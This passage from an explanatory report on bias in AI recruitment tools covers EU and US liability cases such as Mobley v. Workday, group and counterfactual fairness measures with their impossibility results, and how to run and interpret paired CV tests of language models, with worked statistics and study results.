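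They would also let other members of an insulted group sue, citing a case in which the mother of a disabled child won protection from harassment. But the abuse at her workplace was aimed at her, so applying the ruling to people who merely learn of an insult would extend it considerably.

### Stereotyped pictures with no identifiable victim

Suppose the assistant illustrates all its adverts for managers with white men and all its adverts for cleaners with women. Each picture is unobjectionable on its own, and the pattern is visible only across many of them. Under the direct discrimination test, it is unclear whom the pictures treat less favourably. Hacker and colleagues consider the link between such images and a lost job too tenuous in most cases, and without such a disadvantage a claim of indirect discrimination fails too. The pictures are not harassment either, because an image of a smiling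 cleaner is not hostile or degrading in the required sense.

Even a sympathetic court would need to decide what the pictures should have shown. Hacker and colleagues list several possible standards, including equal numbers of each group, each group's share of the population or the occupation, and a target that society has not yet reached. These standards can conflict. If 20% of managers in a sector are women, a generator that depicts 20% of them as women matches the occupation but falls far short of equal numbers.

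Under the Feryn rule, the claim does not need an identifiable victim, but it is difficult because a picture does not clearly state whom the employer will hire. The logistics firm's adverts are closer to such a statement than most images, since they are public and concern real vacancies. If every management advert for three years showed only white men, an equality body could argue that the series discourages everyone else from applying. It would need evidence that the pictures strongly dissuade people, and no ruling has yet accepted that argument.

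Anti-discrimination law applies least to pictures made by general image generators, even though these reach the most people. A picture of "a manager" from such a generator does not concern a particular vacancy, and the EU directive on equal treatment of men and women in goods and services expressly excludes the content of media and advertising.

### Proposals to close the gap

Hacker and colleagues want EU law to recognise intangible harm. They draw on *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling in which the US Supreme Court held that racially separate schools were unequal even if their buildings, teachers and curricula were equally good, because segregation gave Black children a feeling of inferiority. They do not equate the two injuries, but they think the reasoning could cover people who never see anyone like themselves in a model's pictures of successful professionals. One important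 weakness in the analogy is that an image generator compels nobody, unlike the American states that forced identifiable children into separate schools, and its effect on any one viewer is hard to establish.

Hacker and colleagues also propose requiring testing and risk reduction for all general-purpose models, and encouraging developers to randomly vary which groups appear in pictures. Providers could also have to let deployers choose between levels of inclusiveness above a legal minimum. But Hacker and colleagues reject a general duty to produce inclusive content, because of its implications for free speech and because people disagree about what is inclusive.

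Abiri and Towfigh are more pessimistic about the law because an output is hard to trace to its source. This seriously hinders a lawsuit, where an individual has to connect her disadvantage to somebody's conduct. Tracing matters less for a duty to test, because a regulator can count the women in 1,000 generated pictures without knowing why there are so few.

There is also a case for leaving the law roughly as it is. Requiring a concrete disadvantage or a hostile environment means courts don't have to judge every unbalanced image, and it leaves room for political argument, satire and unpopular opinions. Hacker and colleagues accept much of this and acknowledge that no model could represent every group equally in every context. A duty to test for skewed depictions is easier to defend than a new right to sue over them, because testing would expose the skew without requiring a judge to decide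 what proportion of the managers depicted should be women.

### Who answers for the output in the EU

A harmed applicant can usually sue the employer. EU liability for discrimination is strict, so the claimant doesn't have to prove fault. Hacker and colleagues expect courts to attribute the assistant's output to the logistics firm much as they would an employee's conduct. The firm can't escape liability by showing that it bought the software in good faith.

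The user's liability seldom needs separate analysis, because a recruiter using the assistant acts for the employer. If she types "leave out anyone over 50", the employer is liable for that choice, and the log of her request is unusually good evidence for the claimant.

The software company's liability is less certain. Anti-discrimination law currently targets mainly the deployer, in this case the employer, but Hacker and colleagues argue that the two companies should be jointly and severally liable. The applicant could then claim her full compensation from either company, and whichever paid could recover a share from the other according to their contract or their degree of fault. Without a rule like this, the company best able to correct the ranking faces little liability for the harm it causes, unless its customers pass their losses on to it by contract.

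The developer of the general-purpose model may have caused the bias, but it has no relationship with the applicant and may not know that anyone uses its model for hiring. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, cover software but do not count discrimination by itself as damage. The European Commission also proposed a directive on liability for AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

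A person whom a model defames by name may have a better claim under national personality rights than under anti-discrimination law. In a 2013 German case, Google's autocomplete linked a businessman's name to Scientology and fraud. The court held that a search company can be liable if it knows of such suggestions and fails to take reasonable steps against them. Hacker and colleagues think the same reasoning could apply to language models, though it would not help a group that a model merely stereotypes.

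### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most advanced American case concerns whether a software company can be liable for discrimination in its customers' hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and was rejected every time. He alleged both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday replied that it was a software vendor, not an employer or an employment agency.

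In 2024 the judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be its customers' agent. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday the traditional task of rejecting or advancing candidates, and that the ruling relied heavily on how much the software did by itself. A program that only stored CVs would presumably not have made Workday an agent.

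In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* quotes her finding that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Workday later argued that the federal age law does not allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have taken that position, according to the trade publication HR Dive. In March 2026, Law360's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* reported that the judge had nonetheless let the disparate-impact claims proceed.

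A ruling of 22 June 2026 extended the theory to California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that, under the ruling, Workday could be liable without a customer first being found liable. The judge also accepted that California law could apply to applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. One plaintiff may pursue a claim that the software inferred illness from signs such as medical leave. The judge dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and struck out a theory that Workday was liable as a direct employer, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

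These rulings concern what the plaintiffs may try to prove, and no court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its arguments. Workday says that each employer decides which features to switch on and whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it. It also says that 112 employers had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 had not, and that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from both groups. The hearing is on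 9 March 2027.

If the last comparison is sound, it weakens the plaintiffs' case, because it suggests that many of them would have had the same experience without the software. But the comparison relies on the plaintiffs' own accounts of their applications, and a tool could lower older applicants' chances even though most people get rejected everywhere.

None of the three features in dispute generates text or images. One compares a CV with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and the last finds past applicants for recruiters. The agency theory could still apply to the software company behind the recruitment assistant, which ranks applicants for employers in a similar way. It fits the developer of the general-purpose model less well, since no employer has delegated any hiring to that company. The theory also does not settle who would be liable for a discriminatory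 advert.

Employers can still be held liable for discrimination, however the case against Workday ends. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 expressly bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

### *Kistler v. Eightfold*

A separate lawsuit does not require proof of discrimination. In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, two job applicants allege that the recruitment software company Eightfold compiles information about candidates and scores their likely success for employers without telling the candidates. They argue that these assessments are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law best known for regulating credit checks. They also rely on a similar California law. Eightfold's product, like Workday's, is in this respect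 a scoring tool, whatever kind of model it uses.

The federal act requires disclosure before an employer obtains such a report. It also gives people the right to see what a reporting company holds about them and to dispute mistakes. If the theory succeeds, a rejected applicant could demand her file without having to show any gap between groups. Even an accurate file might not reveal discrimination, since a single score doesn't show what the same CV would have received under another name. But she could learn from the file whether the software had scored her at all, which Workday says most of the people suing it cannot show.

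## Choosing a measure of fairness

Anti-discrimination law compares how people or groups fare, but it does not prescribe a single formula for the comparison. The software company has to choose a measure of fairness before it tests the recruitment assistant, and the choice can decide the result, because the same shortlist can pass one measure and fail another. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) warns that this allows "fairness hacking", which means picking whichever measure makes a system look fair.

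### Comparing groups

The standard measures apply to yes-or-no decisions, so suppose the logistics firm interviews everyone on a shortlist of the assistant's top 50 applicants. S = 1 means the assistant shortlists an applicant, Y = 1 means the applicant really is suitable, and G is the applicant's group. The vertical bar means "among", so P(S = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A that the assistant shortlists. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, sorts dozens of proposed measures into three families.

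Independence requires equal selection rates:

P(S = 1 | G = A) = P(S = 1 | G = B)

Demographic parity requires the assistant to shortlist the same share of women as men, so if it shortlists 30% of men, it must also shortlist 30% of women. A tester needs only the decisions and each applicant's group to check this. But the measure ignores suitability, so a firm could satisfy it by choosing men carefully and women at random. Those women would do worse in the job on average, which would give women a bad track record in the next round of hiring. Testers usually allow some difference between the two rates, as in the American four-fifths rule, which compares them as a ratio.

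Separation requires equal error rates, of two kinds:

P(S = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(S = 0 | Y = 1, G = B)

P(S = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(S = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The first equation compares false-negative rates, the share of suitable applicants the assistant misses. The second compares false-positive rates, the share of unsuitable applicants it shortlists. A looser version, "equal opportunity", compares only false-negative rates. In practice, it is hard to find out who was suitable, because the firm never learns how the people it rejected would have performed, and its managers' appraisals of the people it hired may be prejudiced.

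Sufficiency requires a decision to be equally reliable for each group:

P(Y = 1 | S = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = 1, G = B)

This share is the positive predictive value. If 80% of the shortlisted men are suitable, 80% of the shortlisted women must be too. Full sufficiency also requires rejections to be equally reliable for both groups. For scores, the related condition is calibration. In each group, 70% of the people given a 70% chance of being suitable should be suitable. Conventional prediction models often come close to this without anyone aiming for it. There is no reason to expect the same of the assistant, because its scores come from a language model that nobody trained to predict job performance.

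### Comparing a person with a counterpart

Counterfactual fairness concerns individuals. It requires that changing only the protected characteristic leaves the output unchanged. For an applicant from group B with record x, this means

P(S_A = 1 | x, G = B) = P(S_B = 1 | x, G = B)

where S_A is the decision the assistant would have made if the same person had belonged to group A, and S_B is the decision it makes now.

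The simplest approximation is a paired test, which swaps Julia's name for Thomas's and keeps the rest of the CV. This changes only a sign of her sex. Julia's realistic male counterpart might also have had no career break, or studied a different subject, and finding him requires a causal model of how sex affects a career. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) criticises researchers who skip this step and only alter the input text. The paired test can still reveal direct discrimination, but it can't detect a penalty for career breaks, since both versions of the CV contain the break.

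Removing names and other explicit signs of group membership does not guarantee that a system will satisfy any of these measures. A CV contains many features that are each only slightly correlated with sex, and Barocas and colleagues explain that such features can together reveal a person's sex with high accuracy.

### Why the group measures conflict

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, a program that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled 45% of Black defendants as high risk but only 23% of white defendants (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, a 2026 discussion paper from France's financial supervisor). The program's maker, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label was about equally reliable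 for both groups.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. If p is the share of a group that really is positive (reoffenders in her case, suitable applicants in hiring), then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates and PPV is the positive predictive value. The identity follows from counting people. Out of N applicants, pN are suitable, and the assistant shortlists pN(1 − FNR) of them. These make up a share PPV of the shortlist, so the number of unsuitable people on it is pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the number of unsuitable applicants, (1 − p)N, gives the false-positive rate.

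Suppose 50% of applicants in group A and 30% in group B are suitable. In both groups, the assistant misses 20% of suitable applicants, and 80% of the people it shortlists are suitable.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 300 |
| Suitable and shortlisted | 400 | 240 |
| Everyone shortlisted | 500 | 300 |
| Unsuitable but shortlisted | 100 | 60 |
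| Unsuitable applicants | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 8.6% |

The identity gives the same results: 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20 for A, and 0.3/0.7 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.086 for B. An unsuitable applicant from A is therefore more than twice as likely to get an interview as an unsuitable applicant from B. The selection rates also differ, at 50% for A and 30% for B.

Closing the gap in either false-positive rates or selection rates would create another gap. If the assistant raised B's false-positive rate to 20%, it would shortlist 140 unsuitable people from B alongside the 240 suitable ones, so only 63% of B's shortlist would be suitable. If it shortlisted half of B to match A's selection rate, at most 300 of those 500 people could be suitable.

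Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for suitable people in both groups, and the same average score for unsuitable people in both groups. Call these two averages x and y. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its share of suitable people, so p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to

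p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so p must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can't come close to meeting all three conditions unless p is nearly the same for both groups or prediction is nearly perfect. The result doesn't depend on who or what produces the scores, so replacing the assistant with human recruiters would not avoid it.

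These proofs assume the suitability figures are correct. If group B's figure is 30% because managers underrate its members, the true shares may be equal, and the conflict would come from bad measurement. If the difference is real, somebody has to decide who bears the errors. Chhun and colleagues illustrate the options with two groups of 100 loan applicants, in which 80 people in A and 50 in B would repay.

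| Requirement | Loans to A | Loans to B | Good borrowers refused in A | Good borrowers refused in B | Loans to defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal approval rates | 60 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Equal error rates | 74 | 50 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Equal reliability | 80 | 40 | 4 | 12 | 6 |

The figures are illustrative, and other cut-offs would change them. But they show why a lender might prefer equal reliability, which produces the fewest defaults here. A good borrower from group B would not prefer it, because the lender would refuse 24% of good borrowers from group B and only 5% of those from group A.

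### Preserving or correcting existing inequality

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, propose choosing a measure based on the aims of EU law. Suppose the logistics firm treats its past hiring decisions as the correct answers, and a model reproduces all of them. The model makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies both separation and sufficiency, even if the firm's managers spent years turning women away. Wachter and colleagues call a measure "bias preserving" if such a perfect predictor always satisfies it. They found that 13 of the 20 measures in a 2018 review were bias preserving.

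They call the other kind "bias transforming". Equal selection rates and counterfactual fairness are of this kind, because a system that perfectly reproduces past decisions can fail them. With these measures, people have to decide openly which differences between groups they will accept.

The distinction matters legally because EU law has two ideas of equality. Formal equality means treating like cases alike, while substantive equality also takes account of people's unequal starting positions. Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law aims at substantive equality, so a firm that relies on a bias-preserving measure where there is known and unjustified inequality risks a presumption of discrimination. The firm would then have to justify the disparity. Wachter and colleagues don't consider such measures unlawful and recommend them for finding technical faults, such as a model that makes more mistakes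 for one group than another.

Their reading of the law's purpose has wide support among scholars, but they acknowledge that the duties the law places on private firms remain unsettled. A firm can also measure selection rates without forcing them to be equal. If the assistant used a lower cut-off for women to equalise the rates, it would be treating applicants differently because of their sex, and EU law permits such positive action only within limits.

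A middle course is to compare selection rates among people who are alike in some relevant respect W:

P(S = 1 | W = w, G = A) = P(S = 1 | W = w, G = B) for every value w

Suppose the assistant shortlists 40% of applicants without a career break and 10% of those with one, whatever their sex. If half of the women and a tenth of the men have had a break, it shortlists 25% of women and 37% of men. The gap disappears when a tester compares only people with the same break status. This clears the assistant only if the firm can justify penalising career breaks, which is what a court would ask in a case of indirect discrimination. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), an earlier article by the same three authors, proposed a related measure, conditional demographic disparity, which estimates the gap that remains after allowing for such a factor.

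### When identical treatment is the error

Suppose a recruiter asks an AI assistant to plan interviews, and it proposes a telephone call for every applicant, including one who is deaf. A paired test would find no difference between how the assistant treats her and how it treats a hearing applicant. But EU law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for disabled people, so giving her the same plan as everyone else is a mistake.

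Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models rewarded treating groups identically. They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for a distinction between groups. One concerns an American clothes shop that bans headwear: it may turn away an interviewee's baseball cap, but the law may require it to accommodate a hijab. They scored the answers with two measures:

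DiffAware = correct distinctions / all questions that call for a distinction

CtxtAware = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where groups deserve the same answer)

A model that always treats groups alike scores zero on DiffAware, however well it does on older tests, while one that always treats them differently scores badly on CtxtAware. A model that draws 700 of 1,000 warranted distinctions scores 70% on DiffAware. If it also draws 300 unwarranted ones, it scores 70% on CtxtAware, because 700 of the 1,000 distinctions it drew were warranted.

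Two models that scored at least 95% on established fairness tests rarely exceeded 75% on these measures. More capable models did better on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered their DiffAware scores, and could make a model withdraw a correct statement that women were overrepresented in an occupation. Wang and colleagues ran these tests in late 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones they used, so the scores are out of date. The older tests are still flawed, because a test that counts every difference as bias will penalise any model for drawing a correct distinction.

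Half of Wang and colleagues' question sets concern facts, such as what American law allows. The other half depend on values, such as which of two groups a stereotype harms more, so people can reasonably reject the answers marked as correct. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against averaging scores across the sets and leave users to choose the sets that suit their purpose.

### Measuring open-ended text

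The assistant mostly writes comments rather than decisions. It might describe one applicant as "warm and reliable" and another as "decisive". To compare selection rates, a tester first has to turn the comments into numbers, for example by counting those that mention leadership, so the result depends on what the tester counts. Testers cannot calculate separation or sufficiency here, because both compare outputs with correct answers and there is no agreed correct comment on a CV. They can still compare comments on men and women, or on the same CV under two names, but they need many comments per CV because the output varies at random.

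The same ranking can lead to different decisions depending on how many candidates the firm interviews. Selection rates may be equal across groups if it interviews the top 50, but far apart if it interviews the top ten.

Some tests also don't make clear what a fair result would be. A common one asks a model to complete "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as", then compares the occupations. Wang and colleagues point out that these prompts don't specify whether the answers should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. More than half of the benchmarks they reviewed had this problem.

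### Whether a model can be fair in every use

The large AI developer might want a certificate that its model is fair, which the software company could show to its customers. Anthis and colleagues argue that no general-purpose model can be fair across all its uses by any established measure.

One reason is that different uses have conflicting requirements. A lender may need a model to ignore sex, but a doctor asking about treatment during pregnancy needs the model to take it into account. Removing information about sex for the lender makes the model worse for the doctor, and current training methods can't reliably limit the change to one use. Another reason is that populations differ. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Lechner and colleagues that no non-trivial model can perform fairly on every population someone might apply it to.

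The number of combinations is another obstacle. Testing ten uses in 20 countries for six protected characteristics takes 1,200 tests, and adding every pair of characteristics, such as sex and age together, raises the total to 4,200.

A hiring process can also be unfair even when each step is fair on its own. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and each of two filters, tested separately, passes 50 men and 50 women. If both filters pass the same 50 men, but the second passes only the 50 women the first rejects, an employer that requires applicants to pass both will interview 50 men and no women.

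The word "impossibility" in the title is stronger than the argument supports. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop the argument mathematically and that new frameworks might overcome the difficulties. A sufficiently capable model might also learn by itself when sex is relevant, and more capable models do score higher on CtxtAware, which is a small sign of this. But somebody would still have to check that it had done so in each setting, so the logistics firm could learn little from a general certificate about how the assistant ranks warehouse workers.

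Anthis and colleagues think it is feasible to test a model for a particular use, with the people it affects helping to define the harm. They want developers to help by sharing information about how people use their models. They also suggest using AI to generate test cases and judge the outputs, since people can't cover so many settings by hand, though the judging model may be biased too.

### Choosing measures for the assistant

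For the ranking, the software company could start by comparing selection rates between groups at the cut-offs its customers use, because a claim of indirect discrimination usually starts from a gap in those rates. It could then compare applicants with the same qualifications, provided the job needs those qualifications. Paired CVs would test for direct discrimination. Reviewers could estimate how many suitable people the assistant misses in each group by assessing a random sample of applications, including rejected ones, without seeing the names. The adverts need separate measures because they appear before anyone has applied.

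These measures may disagree, so the company should decide before testing which of them can stop a release, and publish the results for all of them. It might care less about a gap in false-positive rates than about a gap in how often the program misses suitable candidates, because an unsuitable applicant loses little by not getting an interview. For a program that flags people for suspected fraud, the gap in false-positive rates would matter more, since each false positive puts an innocent person under investigation.

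## Testing language models for unequal treatment

Economists ran paired tests on employers long before anyone ran them on software. They sent out fictitious applications under different names. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an American experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often. With a language model, a tester can also submit the same application twice to see how much the answer varies.

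### Running a paired test

The software company first has to choose a task that resembles how its customers use the recruitment assistant. The assistant ranks pools of applicants, so asking it for an opinion of a single CV would test something else. Suppose the company assembles 50 CVs for a shift leader vacancy and has the assistant shortlist the top 15. It enters one of the CVs under a man's name, then runs the ranking again with a woman's name on that CV. It keeps everything else the same, including the other 49 CVs, their order, the system prompt and the model version. For each new pair of runs, the company moves the test CV to a random place in the pool, because many models favour whoever comes first.

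With a single pair of names, the company can't separate the effect of sex from whatever else the model associates with "Thomas" or "Julia", so it needs many names for each group. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 different full names per group. A version with no name is also useful. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that one Gemini model rated an underqualified CV lower with a man's or a woman's name than with no name, a difference that comparing men with women would miss.

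Suppose the company uses 200 CVs with ten pairs of names each, which makes 2,000 pairs, and gets these results:

| | Woman's version shortlisted | Woman's version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Man's version shortlisted | 560 | 90 |
| Man's version rejected | 60 | 1,290 |

The assistant shortlisted 32.5% of the men's versions and 31% of the women's, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. The gap comes entirely from the 150 pairs in which the two versions got different decisions. If b is the number of pairs in which only the man succeeded, c the number in which only the woman did, and n the number of all pairs, then

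gap = (b − c)/n = (90 − 60)/2,000 = 1.5 percentage points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n ≈ 0.61 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the gap, from 0.3 to 2.7 points. If the company had put the men's and women's names on unrelated CVs, the same shortlisting rates would have given an interval from −1.4 to 4.4 points, which is compatible with no bias. Pairing narrows the interval by removing the variation in quality between CVs.

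*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* applies McNemar's test to the same two counts:

(|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c) = 29²/150 ≈ 5.6

Chance alone would push this figure above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the gap is statistically significant. But both calculations treat the 2,000 pairs as independent, and the ten pairs made from one CV are related. If the assistant reacts oddly to a particular CV, it may do so in all ten. The usual remedy is a bootstrap, in which the company draws 200 CVs at random from its 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap from all their pairs. It does this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results give a more realistic interval, which in this example could easily include zero.

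The company also needs to know how often the assistant changes its decision when given the same request again. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites tests of clinical AI agents in which six models changed their action in 2.5% to 23.7% of cases when testers repeated a request. If the recruitment assistant changes 7% of its decisions on repetition, then the 7.5% of pairs with different outcomes are mostly noise, and reporting that "changing the name altered 7.5% of decisions" would be true but misleading. Random changes favour men and women about equally, so the evidence of bias is the imbalance between 90 and 60.

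Small tests miss small gaps. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual significance level, the company needs roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × (share of pairs with different decisions)/gap²

pairs. With 7.5% of pairs differing and a true gap of one percentage point, that is 7.84 × 0.075/0.01², or about 5,900 pairs. A company that ran 200 pairs would probably find nothing, and could then announce that it had found no evidence of bias. Large numbers of comparisons cause the opposite problem. At the 5% level, 36 comparisons will produce about two false alarms on average, so testers have to apply a stricter threshold when they make many.

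A tester who finds no gap should be able to show that the test would have caught one. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, planted disparities of known size in their data. They measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably tell disparities of 0.10 or less from zero.

### What the CV experiments found

Researchers have run such tests on dozens of models, with results that point in opposite directions. One of the best-known early studies, Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), tested three embedding models rather than a chatbot. These models turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can find the CVs closest to a job description. Wilson and Caliskan put names on 554 CVs, compared them with 571 job descriptions, and counted which names reached the top 10%. White-associated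 names came out significantly ahead in 85% of 27 statistical tests, one for each combination of model and occupation. The University of Washington summarises this as the models favouring White-associated names 85% of the time, which is easy to misread because the figure is a share of tests and doesn't show how large the lead was in each.

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score CVs from 0 to 100. A later version of the study covered five models and about 361,000 fictitious CVs with randomly assigned qualifications, according to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). The gaps between groups were under half a point, but small gaps matter near a cut-off. If an employer used GPT-3.5's scores and advanced everyone who scored at least 80, a Black woman would be 1.7 percentage points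 more likely to advance than an equally qualified White man, and a Black man would be 1.4 points less likely.

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026; preprint 2025) had 22 models choose between two CVs for the same job, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. The test covered 70 professions and about 30,000 decisions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* asked 14 models for a one-word yes or no on 24,024 pairs of candidates with Black-sounding and White-sounding names. Keita and colleagues had five older models estimate a salary for 2,484 CVs, each in 12 versions. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models that were current in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated, accepted or ranked applicants for jobs, loans and emergency care.

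| Study | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Top 10% by similarity | White names ahead in 85.1% of tests, Black names in 8.6%; men ahead in 51.9%, women in 11.1% |
| An and colleagues, GPT-3.5 only | Score out of 100 | Compared with White men, Black women 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 higher, Black men 0.30 lower |
| Rozado | Choice between two CVs | Women chosen 56.9% of the time |
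| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5 | Yes or no | White names favoured by 2.12 percentage points, men by 1.92 |
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, later models | Yes or no | From no clear gap to 3.01 points in favour of Black names and 5.80 in favour of women |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | Men's estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher; race gaps less consistent |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rating, yes or no, ranking | No gap significant after correction, in 36 planned comparisons |

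### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from testing different generations of models. Among OpenAI's models, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that GPT-3.5 favoured White names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. Generation can't explain all of the disagreement, though, because results for GPT-3.5 also conflict. It gave women higher scores in An and colleagues' experiment, but it answered yes more often for men in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* and estimated higher salaries for men in Keita and colleagues' test. The task and the materials must also have affected the results.

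Rozado's experiments show how much the form of the answer can matter. When the same models rated the same CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, women's average was only negligibly higher, and no single model had a significant gap. A model can rate two similar CVs equally, but a forced choice turns even a faint preference into a decision. An earlier study of charitable aid had reported a stronger effect, with models favouring minority claimants when rating them singly but penalising some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this reversal in hiring and didn't find it. Since they let the models declare ties, their result doesn't rule out a bias that appears only when a model has to pick one person.

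The studies also measure different kinds of advantage. A model could shortlist more women and still suggest lower pay for them. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2024 study in which models favoured some groups when choosing whom to hire but penalised the same groups when setting salaries. The software company therefore has to test each kind of output its assistant produces.

Keita and colleagues changed the descriptive words in CVs as well as the names, using words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women to imitate how people often describe them. In a follow-up on 300 CVs, they gave both versions the same descriptive words and changed only the name, title and pronouns. Three of the four models then gave the male version a significantly higher salary estimate when acting as an ordinary recruiter, but only one did when acting as a senior expert. Changing only the descriptive words raised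 the male estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. Much of the overall gap was therefore a penalty for the style of the women's CVs, which a test that changed only names would have missed.

The context a model is given can matter as much as the CV. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found gaps of up to 12% in interview rates after adding details such as a company's culture and a demand for only the top candidates. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites evidence that the wording of the job advert influences ChatGPT's assessments, which may help explain why some studies find a preference for men. Results may also vary by country. *Are Open Source Hiring Bots Biased Toward Men* describes a test of six mid-sized open models on 332,044 Indian job adverts. When asked to choose between equally qualified men and women, the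 models called back fewer women, especially for better-paid jobs, the opposite of Rozado's result. On caste, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites one study in which models shortlisted more people with dominant-caste names. It also cites a study that swapped names in Indian interview transcripts and found no significant effect.

For current general-purpose models, Vohra and Ravikiran's study deserves the most weight. In hiring, the rate of yes decisions was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for White applicants, with an interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher, so the study would have detected a gap as large as GPT-3.5's. The evidence no longer supports a general claim that language models mark down women or Black applicants because of their names, but it doesn't show that any particular product treats applicants equally. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts, only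 12 base CVs for hiring, and models with step-by-step reasoning switched off wherever possible. The recruitment assistant, by contrast, has its own system prompt and fine-tuning, and it reads its customers' real adverts.

### How the test itself can mislead

Keita and colleagues point out that names suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race and sex, so a model that prefers "Emily" to "Lakisha" may be reacting partly to class. This would not necessarily excuse an employer, since penalizing signs of poverty can disadvantage an ethnic group, but it would change what the provider has to fix. One way to check for a class effect is to compare the model's responses to names from the same ethnic group that suggest different incomes.

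The frequency of the names used in a test can reverse its result. Wilson and Caliskan first chose White names that were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large body of text as the Black names, roughly in line with the American population. When they matched the frequencies instead, Black names were favored in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. Both choices are defensible, since the first represents the applicants an employer is likely to see and the second comes closer to isolating race.

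A model may also fail to recognize the group that a CV is meant to signal. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group in a sample of their CVs, the models were correct at least 98.5% of the time for the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48% of the time for the Native American ones and 8% for the White ones, mostly because they answered that the group was unclear. Finding no gap for Native American applicants would therefore be weak evidence of equal treatment. Young and Matthews cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which the size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on which signal was used for the same group. Dialect can also affect a model's answers, even when the prompt contains no name.

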